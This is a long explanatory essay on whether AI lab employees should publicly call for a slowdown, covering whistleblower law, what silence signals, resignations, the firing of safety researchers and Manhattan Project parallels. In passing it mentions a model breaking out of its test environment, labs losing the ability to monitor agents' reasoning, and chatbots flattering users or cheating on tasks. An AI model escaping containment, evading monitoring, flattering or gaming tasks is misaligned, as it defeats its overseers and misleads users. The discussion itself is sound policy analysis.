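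Communications staff at a lab have reason to remove alarming remarks but hardly ever reassuring ones. A listener should therefore infer very little when an approved speaker sounds calm about the pace of development, since the company might not have let him sound worried. But if he says on an approved podcast that he wishes everyone would slow down, he probably means at least that much.

Nanda was generalising from his own company, and the rules seem to vary between labs. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable wrote in the same discussion that a decades-long global moratorium would be a substantial improvement on the present course. The employee claimed to speak fairly freely in public and to express such views regularly inside the company without much social penalty, but did not expect this to be true at other labs. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute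 also mentioned that Evan Hubinger could apparently say such things and keep working at Anthropic.

These reports come from people who felt able to join a public argument about their employers, so they would not include anyone at Anthropic who felt unable to speak. Still, Hubinger has publicly given a frightening estimate under his own name and kept his job, which is better evidence than a written policy of what employees are free to say.

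Fear can also persist without a definite threat, so changing a contract won't necessarily remove it. A former employee of OpenAI and Google DeepMind recalled a vague dread of speaking publicly, which was stronger at OpenAI. At one point this person hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI or left, yet still feared angering people enough to be fired.

All of these comments came a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation, after which many more employees began to speak. They better explain why employees kept quiet before September 2026 than how much employees risk by speaking now.

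### What the law protects

Most American employees work at will, so an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The constitutional right to free speech restrains only the government, so it doesn't protect an engineer against a private company. Whistleblower laws help in some cases, but Congress has written them piecemeal, often after a disaster. The collapse of the energy company Enron led to one law for people who report financial wrongdoing, and the 2008 financial crisis led to another.

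As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. Laws for private-sector workers generally concern particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's goes further. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body.

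California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some frontier lab employees who report that their lab has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so an employee who foresaw only a break-in at one company would probably not have met it. The act covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. It protects them when they report to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but not when they go to the press.

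European Union law gives more protection to employees who go public. A 2019 directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and the EU's AI Act extended this to breaches of the act itself, with effect from August 2026. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule counts as a breach even if it is technically lawful. The directive also protects people who go public when official reports have brought no action or the danger is imminent. But the report must concern a breach, and no EU rule limits how fast a company may develop AI.

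In May 2025, six U.S. senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Its lead sponsor, Republican Chuck Grassley, worried that the labs' severance and confidentiality agreements discouraged employees from speaking out. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill.

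The bill would apply the "substantial and specific danger" standard to the AI industry. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a security vulnerability, a violation of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer, according to LegisLetter's plain-language summary, *S. 1792*. Someone who suffered retaliation could get her job back and twice the pay she had lost. Sayidali and colleagues add that the bill would stop companies from using arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep these disputes out of court.

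Congress had not passed the whistleblower bill by late 2026. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill in June. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and The Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still trading proposals for the final defence bill at the end of November. If the whistleblower bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it, although the incoming Democratic majorities include three of its original sponsors.

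Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a House proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the proposal, was reworking it in November to override only state laws that are less strict. If Congress overrode SB 53 entirely without passing something like Grassley's bill, employees in California could have less protection than they do now.

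### Why a call for a slowdown falls outside these laws

Suppose an engineer tells a senator that her lab hid a safety incident it was legally required to report. She is alleging a violation, which whistleblower laws usually cover. If she instead says that the lab's newest model can break out of its test environment and that her managers plan to keep running it, she may be describing a substantial and specific danger. Grassley's bill would probably protect her, even if the lab has broken no law.

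Now suppose she says only that the industry is moving too fast and that the government should slow it down. Nobody has broken a rule by moving fast, and she hasn't identified a particular model, failure or decision. Whistleblower laws protect people who disclose information, but she is giving an opinion about policy. If she also reported a specific danger, the law would protect her only for the report.

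Grassley's bill would protect disclosures to Congress, the Justice Department or an employer, but an open letter goes to the public. An employee who included specific facts in such a letter might therefore be unprotected, even though the bill would cover her if she sent the same facts to a congressional committee.

Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code forbid employers from controlling their workers' political activities, and the state's supreme court has read this to include supporting a cause. An engineer dismissed for signing a letter about AI policy could at least try to rely on these sections. She would still have to keep trade secrets.

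Even a good law is hard to use if the employee can't show why she lost her job. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her objections were unrelated to the dismissal and accused her of sex discrimination against a colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody outside the company can establish whether this was retaliation, and they think the uncertainty discourages others from speaking up.

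### What silence shows

Most lab employees have never publicly asked for a slowdown. Whether this is reassuring depends on how likely they would be to ask if they thought one was warranted.

The insider in the earlier illustration, who risks her career by speaking, asks for a slowdown with probability 0.30 if one is warranted and 0.03 if it isn't. The listener initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a slowdown is warranted. In 1,000 such situations, the insider is silent in 140 of the 200 where a slowdown is warranted and in 776 of the 800 where it isn't. A slowdown is therefore warranted in 140 of the 916 cases where she is silent, or about 15 per cent, so her silence should reassure the listener slightly.

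If a contract or an anxious manager cuts her chance of speaking in a warranted case from 0.30 to 0.05, she stays silent in 190 of the 200 warranted cases and still in 776 of the others. The listener who hears nothing then puts the chance that the case is warranted at 190 in 966, or just under 20 per cent, and he has learned almost nothing because she would probably have kept quiet either way.

Pressure to stay quiet can also change how much weight outsiders should give an employee's warnings when she does speak. The effect depends on whether the pressure deters false alarms as much as justified ones.

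| Insider's situation | Chance of asking if warranted | Chance of asking if not | Belief after silence | Belief after she asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added pressure | 0.30 | 0.03 | 15% | 71% |
| Pressure deters only justified warnings | 0.05 | 0.03 | 20% | 29% |
| Pressure deters both equally | 0.05 | 0.005 | 19% | 71% |

If pressure silences thoughtful employees and only people who would complain about anything still speak, they deserve much less attention. A threat to someone's equity seems unlikely to have this effect, because it should deter an attention-seeker at least as much as a frightened researcher. Kokotajlo's warning therefore probably deserved at least as much weight as it would have without the threat. Whenever pressure is strong, though, listeners can infer very little from silence.

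The difference grows when many people are silent. Suppose ten insiders decide independently whether to speak, and all stay silent. With no added pressure, the listener should lower his estimate from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. If pressure has cut each insider's chance of giving a justified warning to 0.05, while the chance of a false alarm stays at 0.03, he should lower it only to about 17 per cent. Real colleagues read the same news and fear the same managers, so their silences are not independent, and he should lower his estimate by less in both cases.

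This is why the secrecy of OpenAI's old agreement did additional harm. A listener who didn't know about the agreement would have taken the silence of ten former employees as strong evidence that all was well, when it should barely have changed his mind. If the company had made the threat openly, he could at least have taken it into account.

Employees can stay silent because they disagree with a slowdown, as well as because of pressure. Nanda did not believe that a ban was politically realistic or that the technical problems were hopeless, and other lab employees in the same discussion opposed a pause outright. Outsiders can't tell whether a silent employee disagrees with a slowdown or wants one and is afraid to ask for it.

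Stronger legal protection would make it easier to distinguish employees who are silent because they don't want a slowdown from those who are afraid to speak. It would also make speaking less risky, so each call for a slowdown might be slightly weaker evidence than before, but silence would be stronger evidence that an employee doesn't want one. Evaluators can gather similar evidence without waiting for Congress. METR has already surveyed and interviewed Anthropic employees about the speed of AI research. If it asked them in confidence whether they wanted a slowdown, and published only the totals, those who said no would provide evidence that their silence can't.

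## Speaking out while employed, keeping silent or resigning

An employee who thinks AI development should slow down can say so publicly while still employed, stay quiet and try to influence her colleagues, or resign. Her choice affects what others can infer from her conduct and how much she can still change inside the lab.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman studied this kind of choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and so gives them more reason to complain. He thought complaints work best when the people making them could leave but haven't yet.

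One of Albert Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to the roads, so the railway lost the people who would have complained most. Its managers could rely on public money, so the lost revenue put little pressure on them. The same could happen at a lab. If the staff who worry most about safety resign first, those who remain are less likely to object to the next risky decision, and a company with plenty of applicants may have little trouble replacing those who left.

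Hirschman also saw that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose output affects everyone. An engineer who resigns from a lab still has to live with whatever it builds. She might therefore stay to prevent something worse, or leave to fight the company from outside. But people who stay to prevent something worse can stay too long. James Thomson, who had worked in President Johnson's administration, described an "effectiveness trap" in which officials who doubted the Vietnam War said nothing, in order to keep their influence for a later, more important decision. When that decision came, they had the same reason to say nothing.

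Speaking out while employed shows that an employee will risk some goodwill at work for her opinion. She can do it again when the facts change, although her managers may lose patience and the public may lose interest. Keeping silent preserves that goodwill and leaves both other choices open, but outsiders learn very little from it, and she can postpone a decision indefinitely. Resigning in protest is usually the strongest signal because it costs her a salary and perhaps shares. But she can do it only once per job, and she loses all her influence inside the lab.

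Leaving without an explanation signals much less. Jacob Coxon left OpenAI a few months before he resigned from Anthropic. The first departure attracted no comparable attention, presumably because people change jobs for many reasons.

Employees may also be able to influence a lab more quietly. In a 2023 career review, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on doing good through their careers, suggested that a good employee can become part of a lab's "conscience" even if she is too junior to influence many particular decisions. It advised her to spend nearly all her time doing her job well, since managers take criticism more seriously from a high performer. But it also warned that people absorb the views of those around them, and might stop worrying about safety without hearing a good reason to. It recommended keeping friends outside the lab and enough savings to quit.

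### The case for taking a public stance

In September 2025, Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau, who writes online as Ishual, published a post called "Safety researchers should take a public stance". It is about people who join a lab to make AI safer, even though they think the race between labs is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment and would prefer a ban.

Bagiński and Buteau asked such people to say publicly that the world should coordinate not to build dangerously intelligent systems, at least until somebody knows how to do it safely. Researchers didn't have to call the industry insane or campaign against their own company. They could say that they would help their lab compete while the race lasted, but supported an agreement to end it. They did have to say it clearly enough for outsiders to understand. A researcher didn't count as having spoken out if her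 own colleagues couldn't tell whether she preferred a ban to racing.

Staff with influence were also asked to press their lab to promise not to retaliate against anyone who spoke out. If the lab refused, they were to tell the public. The third request was for the wider community of people who worry about AI to praise those who joined a lab and spoke out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who joined and kept quiet.

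The main argument is about common knowledge. Many people might support an international agreement if they knew that others would too, but each of them sees colleagues carrying on as usual and concludes that an agreement is hopeless. Bagiński and Buteau also thought silence protected people who had taken a lab job for the money or status, because such people could claim to be working for safety from the inside and nobody could check.

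Buteau included a dialogue based on private conversations with friends at labs. In it, a friend says he would lose face with colleagues and perhaps lose his job if he supported an agreement in public. Buteau replies that this makes no sense, because asking for a rule that binds every company is more loyal to an employer than asking it to accept a burden alone. The friend agrees with the logic but says his colleagues would react badly anyway. In Hirschman's terms, his colleagues treat voice as disloyalty.

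Some readers objected most to the third request. One called it an attempted threat because it told people to speak or lose the community's respect. Another feared that such a norm would pressure people to make statements more extreme than their views. Buteau answered that nobody is owed his admiration. He said that people at a conference give dirty looks to someone who takes all the pizza, and nobody would call that a threat.

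Even if the norm is fair, it would make public statements somewhat weaker evidence and silence more telling, just as stronger legal protection would.

### Nanda's objections and Soares's replies

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagreed with the post from the start. He doubted that a ban was politically realistic and expected governments to carry it out badly if they tried. If he were going to campaign for a policy, he would pick one more likely to happen.

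Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that speaking out could help even if no ban passed. When a researcher says he would rather the world stopped, officials learn how serious he thinks the danger is and may respond more sensibly. What happens after many insiders speak out would be some evidence of who was right. By the end of November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for binding limits, which would have seemed unlikely a year earlier. But President Trump had rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September, and no government had passed a ban, so Nanda's doubts about politics still look reasonable.

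Nanda's second objection was that making a public statement could reduce a safety researcher's influence inside the lab. He argued that either nobody notices the statement, and it achieves nothing, or people inside the lab notice and are annoyed at the trouble it might cause. The researcher then finds it harder to get safer techniques adopted or to persuade senior managers at an important moment. Nanda preferred to write internal memos and circulate worrying examples of what current models do.

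Soares agreed that a brave attempt to change a lab's culture from within was probably better than a public statement, at least for a researcher with no public profile. He wanted well-known researchers to do both. He suggested that a researcher on a technical podcast could mention in passing, and in a friendly tone, that the whole situation was ridiculous and stopping would be better. Nanda replied that the researcher would probably lose permission to appear again. Soares thought that a company that withdrew permission over such a remark was doing something very wrong, and that the researcher should consider working elsewhere.

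The disagreement depends partly on quantities that nobody knows. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher who keeps quiet has a 5 per cent chance each year of improving an important decision at her lab, that speaking out would reduce this to 3 per cent, and that a good law would be worth 50 such improvements. Speaking out is then the better choice if it raises the chance of the law by more than 1 in 2,500. Soares would probably say that it does and Nanda that it doesn't, and no study could measure an effect that small. It would be easier to find out whether public critics lose influence, for example by comparing how often a lab follows the safety team's recommendations before and after some of its members speak. That question doesn't matter for a junior engineer who has no influence to lose.

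Nanda's third point was about what outsiders infer from silence. He said readers were free to be suspicious of him, but asked them to remember that he might simply disagree. Even if half of lab safety staff called for a shutdown, he said, the others would sincerely oppose it, and officials would still see experts who couldn't agree. Other replies to the post partly supported him. One OpenAI researcher wrote that racing to superintelligence before anyone knew how to make it safe seemed really bad, and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid it. A colleague replied that he opposed a ban or pause but was glad the researcher felt free to speak.

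Readers disagreed about how much of a concession the first statement was. Nanda thought it was much weaker than what the post had asked for, because someone who wishes the world could coordinate may still oppose every actual proposal for a ban. Another reader took it to mean that labs should stop racing now, even if that requires substantial sacrifice. An employee who wants her statement to count as support for a slowdown therefore has to say which slowdown she would accept.

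Soares's most important claim was that officials treat silence from the labs as reassurance. He said policymakers were unsure whether the race to superintelligence was real and whether it was dangerous, and were confused that people at the labs never said the world would be better off without it. He distinguished between an employee who says AI carries a lot of risk and one who begs governments to stop every lab, including her own. Elected officials had told him they noticed that employees of the second kind were missing. Nanda asked for details, since Geoffrey Hinton was already giving warnings and a few more names seemed unlikely to matter.

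Soares was reporting private conversations, so other people can't easily judge how typical they were. But researchers could test the claim by giving legislative aides the same briefing on AI risk. They would tell some aides that lab staff want a binding limit, others that lab staff have taken no position, and the rest nothing about lab staff. If Soares is right, aides who hear that staff have taken no position should worry less than those who hear nothing about staff.

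Soares also argued that safety researchers make the race look respectable. Companies cite their safety research to argue that they should be allowed to continue, so a safety researcher who cannot admit that the race is reckless is helping to justify it. He called this alignmentwashing, or safetywashing. If all such researchers resigned together, he said, policymakers would finally ask what was wrong.

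Nanda doubted it. Much of the work that makes a chatbot useful, such as stopping it from flattering users or cheating on its tasks, can be presented to politicians as safety research, and most of the people who do it would not resign. He also thought Soares was reading too much into media rules. The staff who approve interviews have little to do with those who decide how to train a model, so a company could be timid about podcasts and still listen to its safety team. Soares accepted that big companies are often inconsistent in this way, so he advised researchers to challenge the first warning they got. Senior managers would then have to decide the company's policy, and the researcher would learn whether the company stood by its principles. We would learn more about safetywashing from a few documented challenges of this kind than from further argument about what companies would do.

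### The researcher who changed his mind

The former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employee who had felt a vague dread of speaking publicly said in this debate that he used to agree with Nanda but had come round to Soares's view. He now thought that fear of bad publicity spreads through a kind of herd behaviour, in which nearly everyone watches what others seem to find acceptable instead of acting on their own beliefs. People who work quietly from within may reinforce the taboo they hope to weaken, and a few people who speak honestly can break it.

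He proposed that an employee considering whether to speak out look for a clearly reasonable action. If the company fired her for it, everyone would see that the company was in the wrong, and the dismissal would help her cause.

As evidence, he said that years of quiet influence in Washington had mattered little once ChatGPT changed what politicians were willing to discuss. Another participant pointed out that a different explanation fits this example just as well. ChatGPT publicly demonstrated what AI could do, so the example suggests that people change their minds when they see evidence, and it has little bearing on courage. Proof that the open letters of 2023 had changed the debate would support him better, but even then, officials may simply have learned from them that many experts were concerned.

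Participants also disagreed about timing. One had signed the 2023 pause letter and now thought it somewhat premature. He worried that repeated early calls would use up political support that a later, better-timed pause would need. Buteau agreed about the letter, but not about statements in general. A researcher who says an international agreement would be better than a race isn't predicting anything or naming a date, so officials can still quote her years later.

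### Two resignations

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, having lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He was ready to lose his equity rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat to people's vested equity within weeks, so he seems to have kept his. This hardly weakens the evidence of his sincerity, because when he refused to sign, he didn't know OpenAI would drop the threat.

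His exit did not noticeably slow OpenAI down, but it made speaking out easier for others. His refusal to sign was part of the story that forced OpenAI to release former staff from their promises of silence, and he then helped organise the "Right to Warn" letter. He now leads the AI Futures Project, which in April 2025 published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might escape human control. Vice President J. D. Vance said the following month that he had read it. Few researchers inside a lab can reach someone that senior without going through their company.

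Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 drew far more attention, and his announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first shares there would have vested.

*Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, gives the fullest version of Coxon's argument, which distinguishes between his two employers. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger, while those at Anthropic understood it but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Coxon considered this an arrogant gamble for a private company. He was optimistic that American labs could agree to pace themselves after the Hugging Face break-in,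 but thought that preventing a global race might require something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

He did not accuse Anthropic of hiding an accident or breaking a rule. He told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, but was worried about what such pressure would do later. So his resignation gave listeners little new evidence about any particular model. He did have inside knowledge of how his colleagues talked. He said that executives and senior researchers chose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable, but admitted their fears in private.

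That is a claim of preference falsification, which means saying something in public that differs from what one privately thinks. An outsider could only have guessed this, but other insiders could confirm it, and several did. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public," according to The Irish Times.

Coxon truthfully told Mills that he had nothing more to gain from Anthropic's valuation, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that at Stanford University on 9 November he called this stake "blood money", then explained that he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to give the full value to AI safety organisations. The episode is a poor reason to doubt his warning, although it made him look inconsistent. He had accused OpenAI of recklessness and asked for a slowdown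 while he owned the shares, so he was speaking against his own financial interest until he made the pledge.

He also gave up a lot by leaving Anthropic when he did. On 19 November, the day after the company went public, he spoke to protesters outside its headquarters. Most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

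The effect of the resignation is harder to judge. *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days that followed, which grew after the chief executives called for a slowdown. Senators as different as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley wanted investigations. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's post, but he gave the acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face break-in as his reasons, and he is unlikely to have worked out his whole proposal in four days. Coxon probably affected the essay's timing and the size of its audience more than its content. The break-in had already frightened many people at the labs, and the same post a year earlier might have gone unnoticed.

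Coxon has kept speaking since he left. News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) quotes him as saying that a start-up mentality suits a photo-sharing app but not the most powerful technology ever built. He said this around the time of an October New York City Council hearing on AI, where he was due to testify. By November he had concluded that only political action would slow the labs. He can say this freely, but he knows less each month about what Anthropic is doing.

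### Those who spoke and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon almost at once. He estimated the chance of human extinction at more than 10 per cent and wrote that Anthropic was doing its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

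Hubinger's reply was in some ways more informative than the resignation. It is easy to doubt a 27-year-old who had been at Anthropic for four months and worked on a different problem. But Hubinger leads much of the work whose progress he was describing, so the company would find it hard to say that he was misinformed. He was also admitting that his own field had not succeeded, which people are usually reluctant to do.

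Julie Steele at OpenAI called for a slowdown in the same week, and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". Nanda had expected public statements by employees either to go unnoticed or to reduce their influence. The statements by Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch were noticed, though it helped that journalists were already looking for such statements. Hubinger kept his job, and Google DeepMind does not appear to have punished Kirsch. It is much harder for an outsider to tell whether any of them lost influence.

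The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff tried to organise such people. Pamela Mishkin, the former OpenAI employee who announced it two days after Coxon's resignation, said that anyone at an AI company might be wondering whether to leave too. She encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". This is Hirschman's point about voice, that a company has more reason to listen to employees who could credibly leave, especially if they would leave together. The press has reported little about the coalition since its launch. It may have faded or be working privately, which would suit a group whose members have jobs to protect.

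A few weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Steele was not among them. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his account that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

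Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve that ability. He said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking anything. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

OpenAI disputes this. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the researchers' letter. They said they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, but declined to give details, as employers usually do, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A neutral investigator with access to the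 evidence could find out without publishing it.

Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". If they believe her, they will be more careful about both, even if OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss all three.

In the earlier debate, Nanda treated quiet work inside a lab as safer than speaking in public. That autumn, OpenAI fired three people, including two who had dealt with outside experts as part of their work, but not a researcher who publicly called for the industry to slow down. These cases are too few to establish a rule. But confidentiality agreements restrict sharing evidence more than stating opinions, so employees who handle evidence may well run the greater risk.

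Nanda had also predicted that a lab would be unwise to fire someone for speaking, because it would create a martyr. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the dismissals brought the researchers' concerns to a much larger audience. Korbak feared that the company would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of its first embedded assessors, although it limited the assessors' contact with staff. OpenAI had already promised before the dismissals to bring in such assessors, so the publicity may have made no difference, but it would have made a retreat more embarrassing.

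### Scientists on the Manhattan Project

The scientists who built the first US atomic bombs during the Second World War had the same three choices. Some spoke out while employed, some kept silent and some resigned.

In June 1945, a committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report advising against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. The committee argued that such an attack would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons and set off an arms race. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to observers from other countries, in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, but could not see him and left it with an aide. A few days later, four senior scientists on the project, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could think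 of no demonstration likely to end the war. Officials could therefore choose between conflicting opinions from insiders.

Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade President Roosevelt to consider a bomb in 1939, wrote a petition to President Truman in 1945. Seventy scientists in Chicago signed the version of 17 July. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms, and to weigh his moral responsibilities even then. Szilard sent it through official channels, where General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it back until 1 August. Truman never saw it, and an American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, the army insisted on keeping it secret.

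That July, the laboratory's director also had 150 of its scientists polled on how to use the bomb. The most popular answer, with 46 per cent, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Only 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. A confidential survey like this could show what silent employees of AI labs think, but its wording would matter a great deal. A "military demonstration in Japan" might mean an explosion over an empty bay or an attack on a city, and people have argued ever since about which the scientists meant.

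Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, and at the end of the year he resigned and left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. Work on the bomb continued without him. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project on grounds of conscience before the bomb was finished. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was going. They believed he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

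None of the three efforts changed how the United States used the bomb, but the scientists achieved more later. After Hiroshima, when they could speak more openly, many of those who had objected in private lobbied Congress and helped win civilian control of atomic energy in 1946. Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences in 1957, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation in 1995. His resignation had almost no effect as a signal because hardly anyone knew the reason for it, but it left him free to campaign for the next fifty years.

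A reader of the 80,000 Hours review compared AI to the Manhattan Project, asking whether anyone should have joined the project if the physicist Hans Bethe had calculated a 10 per cent chance that the first test would set fire to the atmosphere. Bethe had in fact concluded that it would not. The reviewer replied that it was less clear whether advances in AI are harmful overall, and that a careful lab might greatly reduce the danger. This is a fair point about purpose, since an atomic bomb is meant to destroy things, while an AI model that works as intended may cure diseases.

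The choices were different too. Franck and Szilard were bound by wartime secrecy and were appealing to the same government that employed them. Coxon could reach 100 million people in a day, and lab employees can ask a government to restrain a private company. Only weeks before the bomb was ready, the Chicago scientists asked their leaders not to use it. Employees who want AI development to slow are speaking earlier, when there is more time to act but less proof of what they fear.

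Rotblat's decision to leave is easier to defend than a similar one today because he had joined to stay ahead of a rival and left when he learned that the rival had stopped. An Anthropic employee who accepted the company's bet has received no such news about OpenAI or the Chinese labs. She might still resign because she thinks the bet is wrong, as Coxon did, but she can't say that the reason for making it has disappeared.

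## When many employees speak together: the 2026 letter

Six weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he and more than a thousand other lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Evan Hubinger, Julie Steele and Andreas Kirsch, who spoke out individually in September, and the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired that autumn. If insiders are more persuasive together than one at a time, this letter should show it.

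### What a joint statement adds

Suppose every engineer at a lab wants the industry to slow down, but each has told only a few friends. Each may think she is in a small minority and keep quiet. If a manager privately told each engineer that a staff survey had found overwhelming support for a slowdown, they would all know what the majority wanted, but none would know whether he had told the others.

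A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. A public letter with a list of names comes close to this, because each signatory can see the list and knows that everyone else can too. Separate remarks work less well, because colleagues miss some of them and the different wording makes it hard to tell whether the speakers all want the same thing.

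In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran argued that preference falsification, in which people hide their real opinions, helped to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Many citizens disliked their governments but concealed it, so each underestimated how many others felt the same. Once protest began to look safe, the hidden opposition appeared quickly.

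In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how sensitive such a process can be to a single person. A group of 100 employees might all want to speak out, but each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak before she will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one employee at each. The employee with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which is enough for the employee with a threshold of 1. Those two are enough for the employee with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

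Now suppose the employee with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first employee speaks and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of speakers has fallen from 100 to 1. An outsider comparing the two groups would probably conclude that they held opposite opinions, although 99 of the 100 employees are the same.

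Speaking at the same time solves the problem. In the second group, the employee with a threshold of 0 and the two with a threshold of 2 could agree to publish their names together. Each would have two others speaking with her, the employee with a threshold of 3 would join them, and the rest would follow until all 100 had spoken. An organiser who collects names privately and releases them on one day does this on a larger scale.

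Real employees care about who has spoken as well as how many, so one chief scientist may reassure them more than fifty engineers. The model also leaves out why people have the thresholds they do. An employee with a threshold of 99 might be sincere but timid, or she might have no strong opinion and go along with everyone else, so preference falsification can add signatures as well as suppress them.

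### The text and the people behind it

The letter has two paragraphs and a one-sentence request. The signatories say that AI could make the future "dramatically better" but that this is not guaranteed. They report that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they see "a real risk" that progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They say that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases".

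The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Axios reports that Altman, whose company helped with the wording, told reporters the day after publication that pacing AI as it became more capable was "in everyone's interest". The signatories were insiders, but outside groups and at least one of the companies concerned helped produce the letter.

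Employees could sign by name or anonymously, and the list showed their employer either way. A copy from the evening of 28 July has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Readers can look up the named signatories or ask them whether they signed, but they have to trust the organisers about the anonymous ones. The organisers did know the identity of at least one person listed under a pseudonym. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon said he had signed with his real name, but the organisers thought it would be "cooler" to list him as Roon.

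Those first 1,134 signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 included staff of smaller companies such as Thinking Machines and Mistral, and a researcher at EleutherAI, a non-profit. Job titles range from chief scientist to recruiter and account executive. Like the accountant in the earlier example, some signatories probably have no special knowledge of what the models can do.

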